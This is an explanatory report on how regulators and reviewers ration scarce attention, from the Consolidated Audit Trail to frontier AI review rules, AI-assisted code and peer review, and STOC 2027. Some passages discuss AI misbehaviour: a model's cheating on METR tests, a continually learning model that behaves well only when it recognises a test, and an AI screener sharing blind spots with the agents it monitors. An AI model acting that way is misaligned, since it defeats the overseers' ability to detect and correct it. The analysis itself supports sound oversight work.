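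### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail was supposed to fill that gap with a record of every order in US stocks and options, from the customer's first instruction to the final trade or cancellation. The SEC proposed it on May 26, 2010, 20 days after the Flash Crash, and adopted the rule in 2012. It told the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, to build the system together, but did not approve their plan until November 2016. The first contractor fell behind and lost the job in 2019. The exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

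The exchanges compete with one another, and they and the brokers had to pay for a tool meant mainly to investigate them, so those in charge had little reason to hurry. Trading volume was also far larger than the SEC had expected. The first two rows below come from the SEC, and the third is their ratio.

| | 2016 estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Records per year | 14.6 trillion | 154 trillion (2024) |
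| Annual cost | $55.8 million | $248 million (2025 budget) |
| Cost per million records | $3.82 | $1.61 |

The system costs more than four times the estimate, but it handles more than ten times as many records. Each record seems to cost less than half what the SEC expected, though the years do not match exactly and the two counts may define a record differently. On these figures, growth in trading messages explains the overrun better than waste does. In the options market, price quotes on a typical day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. High-frequency firms can add to the regulator's load at almost no cost to themselves, which is an extreme case of the imbalance that Simon described.

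In July 2025 a federal court threw out the funding plan for the consolidated audit trail (CAT) after Citadel Securities and a trade group challenged it, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025). The SEC relaxed some requirements that September, and the exchanges proposed further cuts. Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026* puts the saving from deleting older records, including everything more than three years old, at $23.5 million to $32 million. The SEC approved shorter storage periods and other reductions on March 27, 2026, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). The audit trail's 2026 budget is about $156 million.

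Deleting old records may be sensible, since investigators probably use them rarely, but it will leave slow investigations with less evidence. Prosecutors charged Sarao almost five years after the Flash Crash, and under a three-year limit the orders from that day would already have been deleted.

Another objection was privacy. The original plan would have linked trades to customers' names, addresses and social security numbers, so a single break-in could have exposed millions of investors. The American Securities Association, a trade group for regional brokers, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". The SEC let the exchanges leave out social security numbers in 2020 and Americans' names and addresses in 2025, then made the removal permanent in January 2026. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) reports that critics renewed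 their complaints in July after a leak of SEC case files. The association has members who pay for the system, so privacy isn't its only motive, but its concern is fair given the leak.

Removing the names made the audit trail safer but less useful. Regulators still have to learn who is behind an account from other sources, including a system of requests to brokers that dates from the late 1980s.

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail from the exchanges and pay for it with money from Congress. The plan would cut annual costs by more than $100 million (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). But the trail's budget had already fallen by $92 million between 2025 and 2026, so much of that saving may not be new. In August, SEC chairman Paul Atkins had said the agency would consider whether it had the resources to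 do this (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). The public can comment until January 25, 2027.

The SEC's proposal would require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, as Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) explains. Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for a fast firm to send thousands of orders. Even a complete record may therefore not show which of two brokers acted first.

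Little public evidence shows that the audit trail has made investigations faster. SEC staff used it to study the January 2021 frenzy in GameStop shares, when small investors drove the price up enormously, and published their findings that October. This took longer than the report on the Flash Crash. The comparison is rough because the audit trail was still incomplete and the staff were asking broader questions. But it suggests that collecting the records is only part of the work, since people still have to interpret them and several offices have to agree on the wording.

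The audit trail also covers stocks and options but not futures. The 75,000-contract sale and Sarao's false orders would both be missing from it.

### Why a price limit can work without a reviewer

MIDAS and the Consolidated Audit Trail save reviewers time after an event and may deter some manipulation, but they could not have stopped Accenture's share price at $20 as it fell to one cent. Trading halts and broker checks can stop such a fall because they work without anyone first having to understand the problem. The SEC approved the first single-stock halts in June 2010 without knowing what had caused the crash. Of all the responses, the case for having reduced harm is strongest for price bands, followed by hard limits at brokers. The evidence for both comes mostly from how they work and from single incidents, because there is no comparable US market that ran without them over the same period.

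Reviewer attention was not the binding constraint during the 2010 flash crash, because a thousand more analysts at the SEC would not have changed what happened in those 36 minutes. They would have been useful in the following months, and perhaps more useful in the years before, when they could have noticed that exchanges had different rules for slowing trading in the same stock.

Automatic limits depend on conditions that stock markets happened to meet. Every trade has a price, computers can compare it with the price five minutes earlier, and almost everyone agrees that a 99% fall in two minutes is a mistake. An unnecessary five-minute pause does little harm, and exchanges can cancel some bad trades afterwards. Finally, exchanges and brokers need the SEC's permission to operate, so they have to apply the limits.

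AI models only partly meet these conditions, because no measure of danger works like a price. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how people scored its cheating, and even a precise figure would not have shown whether the model was safe. Rules can use quantities that are easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training, but these indicate harm much less directly than a stock price indicates a bad trade.

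Whether a pause is reversible depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can suspend it within minutes and restore it later, though customers who rely on it would suffer more than investors do in a five-minute halt. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it. Undoing the damage is harder still, because no authority can reverse the theft of a file the way Nasdaq voided trades.

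Legal authority is the easiest of the three to supply because a legislature could create it, but outside testers do not have it now. The New York Stock Exchange's experience in 2010 is also a reason to apply any pause to all developers. If one company suspends a model and its competitors do not, some of its users will switch to a model that may have been tested less.

Automatic limits are easiest to imagine for AI agents at work, where developers can specify the events they want to stop. A developer can cut an agent's connection as soon as it contacts a computer outside its test environment, or block it from spending more than a fixed amount. A false alarm would lose a few minutes of work. Such a limit would need the care that Knight's should have had, including a check that it stops the agent and doesn't just send an email alert.

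## Rules that decide which AI models are reviewed and for how long

No measure of an AI model's danger works like a stock price, so governments have to choose another signal for when people should review a model, then decide who reviews it and for how long. These rules in effect ration reviewers' time. The table compares the rules in force in December 2026 with New York's, which take effect in January.

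| Rules | What triggers review | Who does it | Time | If they don't finish | Public staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Training compute above 10^25 operations | Developer and outside evaluators | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Developer judges the risk; the AI Office can act later | 145, including 38 in AI safety |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Developer | None set | Release goes ahead | None set by the law |
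| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Developer | None set | Release goes ahead | New office, size not set by the law |
| CAISI agreements | Developer volunteers a model | Federal testers | Not disclosed | Release goes ahead | Drawn from several agencies |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer volunteers a model with strong hacking abilities | National security agencies | Up to 30 days | Release goes ahead | Existing budgets |

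None of these rules requires a company to wait for official approval before releasing a model, the way a drug company must before selling a drug. They differ in how much evidence exists by release day and in what a government can do afterwards.

### The EU's threshold and its 20 days

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Systemic risk means large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most capable models. A developer can count the operations before anybody has tested the model, so applying the threshold takes almost none of a regulator's time. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose such a risk.

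As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more models each year, including some far behind the best. The experts who drafted the safety part of the EU's code of practice assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They thought the threshold might have been right when the Act passed, because it covered only a handful of models then.

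The details are in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Before a release, the developer must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. If it decides the risks are unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead.

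Under the code, testers should have enough time to design, debug, run and analyze their evaluations. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods, so a developer can defend a shorter one. The 20 days also include preparation, so a developer could argue that a team with three weeks to build its tests and one week with the model had received the full period.

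The developer must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already gone through the whole process. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The exception doesn't apply if the developer foresees a materially different way for the new model to cause harm, or knows of any other difference that would make it more dangerous.

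The other exception applies when a developer has searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It may then go ahead without them, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The code therefore permits a release with no outside evaluation if every qualified testing team is busy.

### The AI Office's powers and people

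The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, require safeguards, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if those fail. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

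Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the EU AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. If all of them went to those two teams, the teams would have a combined staff of 110. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

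If the AI Office's safety team only examined releases by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, at their combined autumn pace of about one a week, it would have about 1,500 hours for each release, a fifth of what the FDA spends on a new drug. The team has less time than this in practice because its staff have other work. But releases may also need less review than drugs, since many are minor and the office doesn't have to decide before they go on sale.

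Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants strict enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The office has started more broadly, sending its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) to more than 30 companies (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Sending the requests takes little work, but someone then has to read every response and work out which answers are true.

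Checking the answers may be the harder part. In an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), Pour Demain and others point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as how much computation a company used and how its models scored. Extra staff would help with that only if they had the skills and used the office's right to see the models.

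### Four models in seven weeks

If a developer kept up Google DeepMind's autumn pace of four models in seven weeks, and a separate outside team spent 20 business days on each of the code's four risks, the amount of work would depend on which releases counted as new. The code applies the similarity exception to each risk separately, so a model that has improved only at hacking needs outside testing only for cyberattacks.

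| Releases that count as new | Team-days of outside testing | Average number of teams at work |
|---|---|---|
| All four, for every risk | 320 | 9.1 |
| Two, for every risk | 160 | 4.6 |
| The first for every risk, the rest only for cyberattacks | 140 | 4.0 |
| Only the first, for every risk | 80 | 2.3 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The last column divides the team-days by the 35 business days in seven weeks. With five people per team, the work would occupy about 46 testers in the first case and 11 in the fourth. The team size is invented, one team might cover several risks, and even a similar model needs some quick benchmarks. Even so, the same four models can require anywhere from many testers to none.

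The developer itself decides whether to treat a new model as similar to an older one. It has to justify that decision in a report to the AI Office, normally due by release day, but the full report can be up to 15 business days late if the office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must send an interim report in the meantime, which doesn't have to include the justification. At four models in seven weeks, a new one appears about every nine business days, so the office might receive the justification for one model after the next is already on sale.

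The code has a safeguard against many small steps adding up to a large one. Unless it was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, a reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the AI Office must have its report. A developer therefore shouldn't be able to compare its fourth model with a third that it had tested only lightly. If only the first model had been fully assessed and each later one scored 3% higher than the last, the fourth would be compared with the first and score about 9% higher. A company that submits its report on the first model late must also wait longer to use that model as a reference.

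### What happened with the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have already tried reviewing only the changes to a product and letting its manufacturer do much of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treated Boeing's 737 MAX as a modification of a design it had first approved in 1967, so it concentrated on the differences. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees, who did much of the review on the agency's behalf.

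One difference was software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing made it much more powerful during development without properly informing the FAA officials who needed to know. Faulty readings from a single sensor set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that it had deceived the FAA about the software.

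A congressional investigation blamed both the FAA's weak oversight and Boeing's concealment. More FAA engineers might have noticed the gap, but reviewers had little reason to spend hours on a change they thought was minor. The EU's similarity exception has the same weakness, because the developer describes the differences and outside testers may never see a model the developer calls similar. The FAA relied on delegated review for decades while flying became much safer, so the crashes don't show that it always fails. The agency could never have hired enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft itself.

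### California and New York rely on documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

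No official has to read a company's disclosures before it releases a model, and a company that used no outside evaluators complies with the law by saying so. This costs the state very little. It also gives journalists and researchers information that companies might otherwise keep private, which they could use to shame a company that gave its testers only three days. But a company can break the law by failing to follow its own framework, so it has a legal reason to keep its commitments cautious and vague.

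New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and closely follows California's law. It gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Both states may face the difficulty Simon described, since companies can write safety documents faster than officials can check them. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements its law will matter well beyond the state.

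### Federal testing is voluntary and mostly secret

Companies that have agreements with CAISI let it test models before release, including versions with few or no safeguards. A task force called TRAINS tests the models with staff from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others, according to DeepLearning.AI's *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*. It concentrates on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The government didn't disclose the terms of the agreements.

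*Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, added a second voluntary system in June, for hacking abilities alone. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". CAISI's parent agency has only a consulting role. Measuring ability is a much better guide to danger than counting operations, but someone has to test a model to determine whether it is covered.

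A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The first plan was 90 days, but the White House shortened it amid concern about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Thirty days is about 21 business days, so the American maximum is almost the same as the minimum that the EU's code recommends. But the American period ends before the release to trusted partners, which may leave more time before the public gets the model.

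The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the period might be too short to identify risks, and that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. The order provides no new money, and the service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for the benchmark. Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) that the administration finalized the tests on August 3 without immediately explaining what it would measure or how it would report the results. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished more than five weeks later. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether reviewers are short of time.

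The NSA both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes sending models first to federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers for money. According to the paper, this extra layer of assessment would take more time, but the delay would be manageable because the centers already have secure buildings and technical staff.

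### Evaluators, licenses and judges

Bills in Congress would replace some of these voluntary arrangements. The most heated argument has been over a draft by Anthropic that Politico published on October 16. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a company and its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The company could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

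The government could then ask a judge in Washington to block the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). It would need to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

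*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft and that Anthropic said it would rewrite part of it. One complaint was that evaluators wouldn't need a license. Licensing would let the government refuse or remove an evaluator whose tests were too weak, which matters if developers choose and pay their own evaluators. But officials would have to assess every applicant, which takes the same scarce expertise as assessing models. A slow licensing office could leave too few evaluators for the work, at least in the first years.

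The requirement to go to court would protect companies from officials who want to block a model for political reasons. This is a realistic worry, since the White House banned Claude from military use in 2026 after Anthropic tried to restrict its use for surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the requirement also puts the burden of proof on the reviewer, as US patent law does. If evaluators run out of time before they can show an imminent catastrophe, the government has no case and the model stays on sale.

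Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The argument has some merit, because the administration needed no such bill when it made Anthropic suspend access to one model with advanced hacking abilities.

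In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At the maximum, one continuing violation would cost a company about $91 million a year. The EU's potential fine of 3% of annual revenue would be larger for any company with revenue above about $3 billion. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, and the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, may write a different one.

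### Should a release wait?

People who want releases to wait until review is finished argue that a release is hard to undo and that developers currently lose nothing if outside testers don't finish. A company that had to wait, they argue, would be keen to give testers access, computing power and early warning. Representative Don Beyer criticized the June order for what it still let companies release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). EU officials have warned that competition is pushing companies to release powerful models without enough testing.

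Opponents mainly worry about delay. DeepLearning.AI objects that compulsory tests would put American developers behind foreign rivals, and that large companies might use them to hold back open-source competitors. It would prefer standard tests produced by the market to tests imposed by the government. Slower releases would also keep useful models from people who could benefit, just as slow drug review keeps useful drugs from patients.

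The delay caused by a waiting rule would depend on the number of reviewers. The developer mentioned earlier, with four models in seven weeks, might hand over each model for 20 business days of testing only once it is otherwise ready. If testers can handle all the models at once, each is released four weeks late, and the developer can still release one every nine business days. If they can test only one model at a time, the first is four weeks late and the fourth almost eleven, and the delay keeps growing as long as the developer keeps up that pace.

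Part of the dispute over a waiting rule is about staffing. If there were plenty of testers, the rule would delay a release by a fixed few weeks, and a developer could avoid some of that delay by giving testers an early version. There are too few testers now, so opponents are right to expect a queue. Letting a model go on sale once a review deadline passed would only replace the queue with shallow reviews.

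Opponents of reviewing each model usually prefer alternatives such as liability or the disclosure that California requires. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes and uses no reviewers before release. It gives companies a strong reason to be careful when victims can trace the damage and the company can afford to pay for it. It does much less to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

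The most promising alternative for a body short of reviewers is to audit the company. The number of audits doesn't rise with the number of releases, and auditors could examine how the company decides which models to test fully. Anthropic's draft partly takes this approach, since evaluators would periodically assess a developer as well as its models. The EU code has a weaker version, in which each developer reviews its own safety framework at least once a year.

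Auditors could also randomly check some of a developer's decisions that a new model is similar to an older one. A developer releasing four models every seven weeks would release about 30 a year. If it wrongly called 3 of them similar to an older model, auditors who examined 6 of the 30 in depth would have a 50% chance of picking at least one of the three. Examining 10 would raise the chance to 72%. That might deter a company that feared being caught, since it wouldn't know which models the auditors would choose. But the audit could come months after a dangerous model went on sale, and even a company with excellent procedures can make one. Auditing therefore works best alongside full review of the few models that are clearly more capable than any before them.

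### Models that keep learning after release

All these rules assume that testers examine a fixed version and that the developer then sells that same version. Most AI models stay fixed between updates, even if they can look up notes on earlier conversations. A model with continual learning would change its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, while people were using it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to help with hacking tools when evaluators test it. After release, some users object to its refusals, most of them with good reason. The assistant gradually learns to refuse less, although nobody has attacked it or decided to change it.

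Under the EU code, a developer that deliberately makes a material change to a model must complete a new full assessment before releasing the change. This rule doesn't fit gradual change well. A developer that had to repeat the assessment for every small update could never release anything, but without any reassessment the original would soon be out of date.

The initiative suggests setting a limit on how far a model may drift before somebody must test it again. Suppose the limit is a change of 2 percentage points in how often the model refuses dangerous requests, and the rate falls by 0.1 points every working day. The model would reach the limit in 20 working days. The EU code recommends the same amount of time for a single evaluation, so testers would never catch up. If the rate were equally likely to rise or fall by 0.1 points each day, the model would take 400 working days on average to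 reach the limit. The workload therefore depends heavily on whether the drift has a direction, as it does in the example of the coding assistant.

A continually learning model could also learn from frequent tests and behave well only when it recognized one. The EU code already forbids developers from training on outside evaluators' test runs without permission, and such a model would need a reliable way to keep tests out of what it learns from.

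The initiative hopes software could eventually check, after each batch of updates, whether the parts of the model responsible for refusals still work, which would take few human hours. Current methods for studying a model's internal workings aren't good enough for this, since they mostly assume the model doesn't change. If developers can find a way to separate the parts that make a model safe, they might also keep those parts fixed while the rest learns. In January 2026 the initiative thought continual learning at scale was still fairly distant for frontier models. For now, a developer can get some of the benefits of continual learning by letting a fixed model consult a memory. If a harmful entry gets into the memory, the developer can delete it without repairing the model.

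## Using AI to do part of the reviewing

AI models read faster and more cheaply than people, so they might relieve a shortage of reviewers. An oversight body could use a model to sort items so that people read only some of them, to draft reviews for people to check, or to make the decisions. Programmers who review each other's code have started to use AI in similar ways. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), between 13% and 25% of developers used AI to decide where to direct their attention, depending on the task. Between 39% and 46% had it draft comments that they then revised, and 13% to 23% let it comment on its own, which gives it less authority than approving the code would.

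People still have to check the sorting, read the draft or answer for the decision. AI eases the limit on human attention only if this work takes less time than the review it replaces. Otherwise, the limit just moves to the new work. In the same survey, 89% of developers said they checked whether AI comments on the code they were reviewing were valid.

### A company that doubled its code

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they take effect). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44. The company's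 total number of pull requests tripled, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the surge, there were about 310 at the end. The number that people commented on rose from roughly 39 to 65, but the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Late in the study, the company also began to let some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval.

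The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, though it should have risen if overloaded reviewers were letting more bad code through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. Reviewers were short of time, since AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to approval. But the reading they gave up does not seem to have been preventing many reverts. The AI reviewers may have caught the same errors, or people may have skipped mostly safe changes, but the study cannot show which.

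Reverts are also a narrow measure of quality. Developers usually undo a change because it breaks something soon and visibly. They have no reason to undo a change with a security hole that nobody has found, or working code that nobody at the company understands. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain, so the results can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a gradual decline. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it.

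The result counts against the idea that less human review always means more failures, but it applies best to work that can be undone, such as a software change that a company can reverse in minutes. It applies less well to drug regulation, where a mistake can leave a patient with irreversible liver damage.

Human review of public code has also declined. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when contributors were weighted equally, so a small number of prolific people probably account for it. Among the heaviest users of automation (termed "fleet operators"), the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about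 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so some of them were already working with little review.

### AI reviews of research papers

Scientific conferences have tried AI review on a larger scale and asked people what they thought of it. AAAI, a major AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers added one clearly labeled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. The system examined each paper in five stages, including one for correctness in which it could run code, and then criticized and revised its own draft. It reviewed all the papers in less than a day, for under $1 each.

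Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 survey responses. On a five-point scale, they rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones at identifying technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews overemphasized minor issues and made more technical errors of their own. About 47% of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered said the AI had found problems that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, but these answers suggest that AI and human reviewers notice different things.

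The organizers didn't design the pilot to save human time, and it didn't save any. The AI gave no scores and replaced nobody, and the conference still needed more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. As Simon would have predicted, the extra reviews mostly gave people more to read. Respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long, and only 14% of the reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

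More recent models may be good enough to replace some human reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of 124 social science and other papers with 134 reviews by well-paid experts. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews, and GPT-5.5, from a different company, judged them against the human ones. It rated Claude's better in 132 comparisons, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). The AI reviews also contained about a third as many incorrect claims. Three former journal editors, who did not know which reviews the AI wrote, chose the AI's 26 times out of 30, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026).

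The reviews were meant to help authors improve a draft. The experiment did not test whether the revised papers were better, and neither reviewer had to decide what to publish. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, argues that this decision still needs an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. Other comparisons have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a comparison covering 119 articles at the medical journal BMJ Open, where human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another covering 40 heart research papers, where two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

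AI can now draft a useful review of a paper, probably a better one than many overworked people would write. It is much less clear how many expert hours this saves. Neither the FDA's Elsa assistant nor the Patent Office's search pilot has produced a measured saving.

### STOC 2027

AI speeds up reviewing, but authors can use it too, which may increase the number of papers to review. The clearest current case is STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In November 2026, the public list for its 2027 edition showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions.

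STOC first used AI to help authors by letting them opt in to automated feedback on their papers for its 2026 edition. ICML, a machine learning conference, says it then gave authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers in January 2026, usually within half an hour, and did not show it to reviewers. Such feedback can save reviewers time if authors fix their mistakes before submitting. It can also make weak papers harder to recognize, because polish used to be a rough sign of effort.

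In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the STOC program committee said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Under the 2027 policies, nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

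The video shifts some of the burden of a submission back to the author. Somebody who understands a proof can explain it quite easily, but somebody who doesn't will struggle to do so convincingly. Watching ten minutes of each video would take the committee about 280 hours, far less than checking 1,665 proofs would. But the video only tests whether the author understands the proof, which can still be wrong. If the author writes the proof in a form that a computer can check, software can verify it without using a reviewer's time. A person still has to judge whether the theorem means what the paper says it does and whether it matters.

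The five-paper limit probably does less, because it only restricts very prolific authors. If a thousand people each submit two papers instead of one, the workload doubles and nobody comes near the limit.

It is too early to say how well the rules work. The number of submissions doesn't show how many of the extra papers AI wrote, how good they are or how many hours reviewers spend on each. Even after the committee announces its decisions, it will be hard to tell which rule helped, because the conference introduced them all at once. The committee also can't know how many papers would have been submitted without the rules.

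Better reviewing might not solve the conference's problem. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that AI tools increasingly produce work comparable to papers at the major conferences, almost without human help, and proposes sorting submissions into tracks. If most of the 1,665 papers are correct and interesting, reviewer attention is no longer the binding constraint. The committee still has to reject many of them, because the conference has limited places and its audience can follow only so many talks.

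### When the reviewer has the same blind spots

An AI reviewer may be a poor judge of AI work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and had people grade the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard the group expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater ability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

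Self-review can also be too lenient. R&D World describes an experiment in which AI agents carried out research projects and used several AI tools to review their own drafts. One agent's self-review mostly returned "weak reject" for work that human experts rejected outright. When the review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. The tools found some of the problems the experts later raised, but the agents largely failed to fix them.

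Suppose AI agents at a company produce 1,000 transcripts a week, of which 50 contain serious misbehavior. The company's reviewers can skim all 1,000, but at that speed they miss 20 of the 50. So the company has an AI model screen the transcripts first. The model clears 900 and sends the other 100 to the reviewers, who can now spend ten times as long on each. If they miss nothing at this pace, the only misses are the bad transcripts among the 900 that the model cleared.

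In tests with planted misbehavior, the screener catches 90% of the bad transcripts, so the company expects it to miss 5 a week. But the screener may be closely related to the agents, and both may classify some kinds of misbehavior as harmless. The table assumes that the screener misses everything in this shared blind spot and 10% of the rest.

| Share of bad transcripts in the shared blind spot | Bad transcripts missed | Bad transcripts found |
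|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 45 |
| 20% | 14 | 36 |
| A third | 20 | 30 |
| Half | about 28 | about 22 |
| All | 50 | 0 |

If the screener's blind spot covers more than a third of the bad transcripts, the company would do better with its hurried human reviewers. At one third, only 20 of the 900 passed transcripts are bad (2.2%), so the screener would still look very reliable to anyone who checked a handful of them.

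The company would also find less misbehavior as the blind spot grew, and could easily take this as a sign that its agents were improving. People could tell whether there were 5 misses or 28 by carefully reading a random 200 of the passed transcripts. They would expect to find about one bad transcript if there were 5 misses, and about six if there were 28. This check would triple their workload for the week, but they wouldn't need to do it every week.

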